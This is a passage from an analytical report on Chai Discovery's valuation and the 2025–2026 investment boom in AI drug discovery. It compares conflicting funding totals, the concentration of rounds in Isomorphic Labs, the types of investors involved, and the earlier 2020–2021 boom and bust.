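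The disagreement is mostly about the size of the fees. If Lilly pays about $50 million a year and the other large customers pay something similar, Chai is already close to the fee in the example and mainly needs to sign more companies. In that case, the price is ambitious but reasonable. If $10 million is typical, each customer would have to pay seven times as much, which would bring in far more revenue than either Schrödinger or Certara has ever earned. The only public evidence for the higher fee is one unsourced figure, so the price is hard to justify from outside, though the investors have presumably seen the contracts.

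### Figures to watch

Several figures would help to settle the question:

| Figure | Would favour the investors | Would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2028 | About $285 million or more | Well under $100 million |
| Renewals | Longer contracts at the same or higher fees | Lower fees, or customers leaving |
| Use by each customer | Dozens of programmes | A few difficult targets |
| Chai's staff | Grows more slowly than revenue | Grows with every custom model |
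| Customers' other suppliers | Customers drop rival systems | Customers keep several and compare prices |

The $285 million is what Chai would reach in 2028 if it started at $150 million in 2026 and grew at a constant annual rate to $1.4 billion in 2033. Falling somewhat short would be only weak evidence that Chai will miss the 2033 figure, since young companies rarely grow at a steady rate.

Chai is private, so it doesn't have to publish any of these figures. It would have to disclose its revenue, and probably its dependence on a few large customers, if it applied to list its shares on a US exchange. Until then, renewals may be the easiest to observe, because Chai has announced nearly every agreement and would have good reason to announce an extension with Lilly.

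## The investment boom in AI drug discovery

Much of the press treated Chai's Series C as a sign of a boom. The Next Web called it the latest evidence that AI drug discovery had moved "from promise to deployment". In June 2025, Axios (2025) had already described the field as one of the hottest in life sciences. But that September, Fortune reported that investors' confidence was starting to waver, and in December eWeek presented Chai's Series B as an exception in a year with fewer than half as many deals as 2021. The outlets disagreed partly because they used different totals.

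### Why the yearly totals differ

Most of the totals come from PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private investments. IntuitionLabs found two PitchBook figures for 2025, one of $3.8 billion in an analyst note from January 2026 and one of $11.4 billion in a Forbes article from June.

The $3.8 billion total for 2025 probably continues a count that PitchBook's analysts had described two months earlier. *AI in Drug Development* (Riccio, 2025) reported $3.2 billion in 135 deals over twelve months. The count covers drug developers that started out with AI and companies like Chai that sell AI tools and services to drugmakers. The second group accounted for 62.5% of the deals. According to Quartz, PitchBook had counted $2.7 billion for the first three quarters of 2025. That would leave $1.1 billion for the fourth quarter, close to the $1.02 billion in *All the fundraising deals in the AI in drug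 discovery market*, a separate count by the market research firm New Market Pitch.

It is less clear what the $11.4 billion includes. The best clue is that the same Forbes article's figure for 2024, $5.6 billion, matches Silicon Valley Bank's total for biopharma companies that focus on AI, as Anderson (2025) reported. A count like that can include companies that use AI to run clinical trials, or fairly conventional drug developers that use some machine learning. PitchBook's customers can also search its database for companies that use AI. Zercher (2026) points out in *Pharma Biotools VC Trends* that such a search finds many companies that aren't mainly AI businesses. The $11.4 billion therefore most likely comes from a broad search, and the $3.8 billion from a narrower list chosen by analysts.

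Late reporting of deals can't explain the gap. PitchBook's January analysis put all investment in AI drug discovery since 2019 at just over $17 billion. The broad count gives $17 billion for 2024 and 2025 alone, which would leave almost nothing for 2019 through 2023.

The slump described in the Fortune and eWeek articles comes from a third PitchBook figure, which the Financial Times had reported. It covers only about 40 deals in 2021 and fewer than 20 in 2025, so it must use a much stricter definition than the 135-deal count. *AI Biotech Funding*, a 2025 IntuitionLabs report, has a much broader series that also includes healthcare companies.

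| Count | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, via the Financial Times | $1.8 billion | – | – | About $0.9 billion by September |
| New Market Pitch | – | – | $1.5 billion | $2.7 billion |
| PitchBook's analysts | – | – | – | $3.8 billion |
| PitchBook, via Forbes | – | – | $5.6 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Silicon Valley Bank | – | $1.8 billion | $5.6 billion | – |
| AI biotech and healthcare, via IntuitionLabs | $12.5 billion | $4.8 billion | $6.7 billion | – |

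Two counts cover both 2024 and 2025. Funding for AI drug discovery doubled between those years on Forbes's figures and rose 76% in New Market Pitch's *What are the fundraising trends in the AI in drug discovery market?* (2026). Overall biopharma funding fell by a fifth over the same period, according to Fierce Biotech's *Biopharma funding dropped 20% in 2025*. AI companies therefore did well in 2025, although eWeek was still writing about a slump that December.

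### Two-thirds of the money went to one company

For 2026 there is a list of individual rounds. Cure (2026), a healthcare innovation centre, tracks rounds of $10 million or more and had reached the end of October. Three more rounds from November appear in Dogum, in *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*. Together they give these totals:

| Period in 2026 | Rounds | Total | Largest round | Total without it |
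|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 8 | $0.99 billion | Earendil Labs, $787 million | $0.20 billion |
| April to June | 8 | $2.30 billion | Isomorphic Labs, $2.1 billion | $0.20 billion |
| July to September | 18 | $1.81 billion | Chai, $400 million | $1.41 billion |
| October and November | 5 | $5.59 billion | Isomorphic Labs, $5 billion | $0.59 billion |
| All | 39 | $10.69 billion | | |

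Isomorphic's two rounds add up to $7.1 billion, or 66% of the total. The five largest rounds, which also include those of Earendil, Chai and the drug developer Enveda, make up 80%. The median round was $48 million, about an eighth of Chai's.

Without Isomorphic, the growth looks much smaller. The other companies raised $3.6 billion in 2026, with December still to come. In 2025, excluding Isomorphic's $600 million, they raised about $3.2 billion by PitchBook's narrower count or $2.1 billion by New Market Pitch's. That is an increase of 12% to 72%. The range is wide because the lists for the two years don't include exactly the same kinds of companies.

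The third quarter is the best evidence for a broader boom. Investors funded 18 companies, more than in the whole first half, and the total excluding the largest round was seven times that of either earlier quarter. Part of this increase may be an artefact, because Cure first published its tracker in July and could have missed some earlier rounds. BioCentury's *AI biotechs punched above their weight in 1H26 venture megarounds* (2026) counted seven AI rounds of at least $200 million in the first half, while Cure lists only two. BioCentury uses a broad definition, counting biotechs that describe AI or machine learning as part of their work. Forbes, using PitchBook data, put the year's total at $5.5 billion by early June, compared with $3.2 billion on Cure's list. On that broader basis, Isomorphic's share would be closer to half, which is still unusually large.

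BioCentury also found that AI companies received half of the $200 million rounds but less than a quarter of all financings. Their median round was smaller than that of other biotechs, and the total number of biotech deals was near a ten-year low for a first half, so a typical AI biotech raising money in early 2026 would have seen little benefit from the boom.

One round can reverse an analyst's conclusion. Early in 2026, New Market Pitch counted $308 million for the year so far, down from $1.04 billion in the same period of 2025, and concluded that investors had moved away from very large rounds. That total can't have included the $787 million round Earendil announced in March, which made up 81.5% of New Market Pitch's final figure for the quarter.

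### Chai's best-funded rivals

Isomorphic raised $5 billion in its second round of 2026, six months after its first. Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round, according to *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (Dina, 2026). Isomorphic didn't disclose its valuation, but Bloomberg had reported one of about $50 billion, 13 times Chai's. The round is larger than the previous record for a biotech, which BioSpace puts at the $3 billion Altos Labs launched with in 2022.

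Isomorphic has so far worked mostly on small-molecule drugs. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, now wants to expand into "pretty much all modalities", including biologics, which would make it a more direct competitor to Chai. Isomorphic has more than 20 programmes under way and none in trials. Hassabis first expected trials by the end of 2025, then by the end of 2026. In November he declined to give Bloomberg a new date, though he said the company's regulatory submissions were on track.

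Xaira launched in April 2024 with more than $1 billion (Lazzaro, 2024, *AI for drug discovery draws a $1 billion launch*). Its investors had committed that money but may not have handed it all over at the start. IntuitionLabs reports that two years later Xaira still hadn't named a disease area, a drug programme or a customer.

The other large rounds went to companies with quite different businesses:

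- Earendil designs antibodies and develops its own drugs. Its $787 million is the sum of several financings that it announced together.
- Basecamp Research, in London, raised $140 million in September at a valuation of $800 million. Its models design long DNA sequences, with the aim of reprogramming a patient's cells inside the body.
- Anew Labs, which ByteDance spun out, raised $290 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion. It designs both small molecules and antibodies, and ByteDance still owns 56%.
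- Boltz raised $110 million in November. It sells access to its open models, so its business is the closest to Chai's. Dogum reports that it works with six of the 20 largest drugmakers.

Some of this money goes from one startup to another. Cure lists Chai and Boltz among the customers of Adaptyv Bio, which tests AI-designed proteins in an automated laboratory and raised $40 million in August.

Companies have also raised money on stock markets. Insilico raised about $293 million when it listed in Hong Kong on 30 December 2025, with Lilly among its main investors. In the first half of 2026, 18 biotechs of all kinds went public, compared with eight in all of 2025, according to BioSpace's *5 largest VC rounds of H1 2026* (2026). A listing may still be difficult for companies with valuations like Chai's. In BioSpace's *AI-Focused Biotech Unicorns Face Chilly Market Where IPOs Aren’t Guaranteed*,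 PitchBook analyst Kaz Helal said that few biotechs stay above $1 billion for long.

### Where the money comes from

#### Technology investors

Venture firms known for investing in software led the largest rounds. Thrive Capital led Isomorphic's May round, and Thrive and Sequoia have each invested in both Isomorphic and Chai. Thrive partner Vince Hankes explained the appeal to Fortune by comparing drugs to aircraft. Engineers design aircraft with software and simulation, he said, and nobody would want to fly in one designed by hand.

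Specialist biotech investors have been more cautious. RA Capital, one of the best known, invested in four of the rounds on Cure's list, none larger than $75 million. Ben Zercher of PitchBook told BioSpace that this was probably healthy, because technology investors could fund companies like Isomorphic while everyone else concentrated on developing drugs.

AI drug discovery depends on investors for whom it is a minor interest. Venture firms worldwide invested $170.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, driven by a few huge AI deals, according to Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). The $1.8 billion of AI drug discovery funding on Cure's list for that quarter is about 1% of this total. Technology investors could double the field's funding by moving another 1% of their money into it, and they could withdraw that money just as easily if they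 lost interest in AI.

Dimension, which has backed Chai since its seed round, specialises in companies that combine technology and biotech. Dimension announced a new $800 million fund a week after Chai's Series C, according to *Dimension restocks with $800M to capitalize on AI’s ‘rapid ascent’* (Fidler, 2026). By then it had invested in 35 companies, and Anthropic had recently bought one of them.

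#### AI laboratories

OpenAI, one of Chai's first investors, also bought Orchestra Bio in October 2026. The purchase should help OpenAI's agents connect scientific findings with decisions about drug development.

In April Anthropic bought Coefficient Bio, a startup with nine employees, for roughly $400 million, or about $44 million per employee. *Anthropic Acquires Startup Coefficient Bio for About $400 Million*, by Muppidi and Palazzolo, first reported the deal. Anthropic paid in its own shares, so the deal added no cash to research. The team joined an Anthropic group that builds tools for the biotech industry. In October Anthropic disclosed that it had also bought Mithril Medicine, a one-person company working on muscular dystrophy. That purchase gave Anthropic its first drug programmes. Anthropic's Anthology Fund is an investor in both Chai and Basecamp.

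These laboratories have reasons to invest beyond the financial return. Biology gives them difficult problems to test their models on and large companies to sell to. They can also easily outspend the startups they fund. Anthropic raised far more in its November stock market listing than Chai has in total.

#### Governments

Isomorphic's May round included state money from Abu Dhabi's MGX, Singapore's Temasek and the UK's Sovereign AI fund, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026). All three invested again in November. The NATO Innovation Fund backed Basecamp, and a Shanghai state fund backed Anew Labs. None of the announcements gives the size of each investment, so the state share of the total is unknown.

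Governments also have an interest in building a national industry, and one large round can sharply raise a country's funding total. Isomorphic accounted for £1.55 billion of the £2.05 billion that venture investors put into UK biotech in the second quarter, according to European Biotechnology's *Isomorphic megadeal lifts UK biotech funding to five-year high* (2026).

#### Drugmakers

Drugmakers sometimes buy shares in AI companies. Bristol Myers Squibb, a Chai customer, led a $237 million round for Pathos AI in October and on the same day got exclusive use of Pathos's software for its neuroscience programmes. Lilly has invested in at least three of the companies on Cure's list, including the antibody designer BigHat Biosciences. Drugmakers provide more money through research and licensing agreements than by buying shares.

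Headlines about these agreements often give only the maximum value. *Big Pharma Bets Big on AI* reports in its headline that Lilly is giving Insilico $2.75 billion, but the upfront payment was only 4% of that. Tech Brew noted that the milestones for the rest could take many years to reach.

Other agreements have similar maximum values. Sanofi's January agreement with Earendil could reach $2.56 billion, according to BioWorld, and Insilico's agreement with SK Biopharmaceuticals could exceed $2.5 billion. The maximums of these three agreements total $7.8 billion, more than twice what all the companies on the 2026 list except Isomorphic raised from investors. Most of that money will probably never be paid.

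Under its May agreement with Genesis Molecular AI, Incyte paid $80 million in cash and bought $40 million of Genesis's shares. Genesis can earn up to $232 million more for each of five targets, or $1.16 billion if all five succeed.

### The boom of 2020 and 2021

AI drug discovery has had a boom before. Schrödinger went public in February 2020 and AbCellera that December, during a pandemic that had made biotech popular with investors. Recursion raised $436 million when it listed in April 2021. Exscientia followed in October, and BenevolentAI listed in Amsterdam in April 2022 at a valuation of up to €1.5 billion.

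The decline began soon afterwards, as interest rates rose and several of the companies' leading drugs had disappointing trial results. BenevolentAI cut about half its staff in 2023 after its eczema drug failed, restructured again in December 2024, and delisted in March 2025 before merging with Osaka Holdings. Exscientia dismissed its founder and chief executive in early 2024. That August, Recursion agreed to buy the company for $688 million in shares, about a quarter of Exscientia's value at listing. The merged company shelved three drugs in May 2025 to save money.

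Venture funding for biopharma as a whole also fell 45%, from $54.6 billion in 2021 to $29.8 billion in 2023, according to PitchBook's *Q2 2025 Biopharma VC Trends* (2025). PitchBook's *Q2 2025 Pharma Biotools VC Trends* (2025) reports a 54% drop in funding for companies that make tools and software for drug research, from $11.6 billion in 2021 to $5.3 billion in 2024. The broad AI series from IntuitionLabs had fallen 62% by 2023. Funding for AI companies may have fallen a little more than the rest, but most of the decline came from the wider market.

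The recovery in biotech funding also extends beyond AI. BioPharma Dive (2026) found that biotechs of all kinds raised more than $9.1 billion in the first half of 2026, the most for a first half since 2022. Even if the boom in AI drug discovery is real, Chai would probably have found investors more generous in 2026 than in 2023, whatever kind of biotech it was.

### What has changed since then

The technology is much better than it was in 2021. Several companies can now reliably design an antibody from scratch, which none could do then. Some AI-derived drugs have also reached Phase 3 trials, though none discovered entirely by AI has been approved.

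Investors have also become more interested in companies that sell software and services. Zercher attributes the 2025 rebound in research tools to companies with recurring revenue, which can start selling without waiting for a drug's approval. Chai fits this description well. But funding for research tools fell from $1.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $1.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Zercher, 2026, *2026年一季度制药生物工具风险投资趋势*).

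Large drugmakers were interested in AI drug discovery years before Chai's Series C. In December 2021, Roche and its subsidiary Genentech promised Recursion up to $12 billion, with $150 million upfront. A month later, Sanofi promised Exscientia up to $5.2 billion, with $100 million upfront. By mid-2026, Recursion had received only a little over $500 million from all its partnerships. Chai's customers seem to be paying for something they can use immediately, which is an important difference, but having well-known customers didn't protect the earlier companies.

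Valuations are also harder to check because Chai, Isomorphic and Xaira are private. A drop in their value may not show until they next raise money, whereas Recursion's investors could follow its decline on the stock exchange every day. Investors still pay extra for AI. The median valuation of biotechs that had used AI from the start was $78 million in 2024, compared with $40 million for biopharma companies generally, according to Fierce Biotech's *AI may be the key to reigniting VC interest in biotech*.

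### "From promise to deployment"

The phrase in The Next Web's headline apparently came from Meier, Chai's chief executive. Index partner Nina Achadjian used similar language when she said the founders had already reached real-world deployment. Both have a stake in Chai, and the headline applied their view of the company to the whole field.

The phrase is fair for Chai if deployment means that drugmakers have the software and their scientists use it. Other suppliers have reported similar progress. Boltz says use of its models by paying customers grew 50-fold between June and November 2026. Tamarind Bio, which runs other developers' models for drugmakers, says its revenue grew sevenfold in a year. Neither gave a starting figure, and growth from a small base is easy, but figures on use are better evidence of deployment than the size of a funding round.

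Much of the field isn't deployed even in this sense. Xaira has announced no customers. Isomorphic, which received most of the year's money, designs drugs for itself and its partners and has yet to start a clinical trial.

Readers could also take the phrase to mean that AI-designed medicines are reaching patients, but Chai's designs are years away from that. The Next Web warned that the hard part was still to come. It also quoted a forecast that the AI drug discovery market would grow from $2.35 billion in 2025 to $13.7 billion in 2033, or about 25% a year. On those figures, investors put more into the field in 2025 than its customers spent, even by PitchBook's narrower count. To reach annual revenue of $1.4 billion by 2033, the amount in the earlier example of a threefold return, Chai would need about a tenth of the market.
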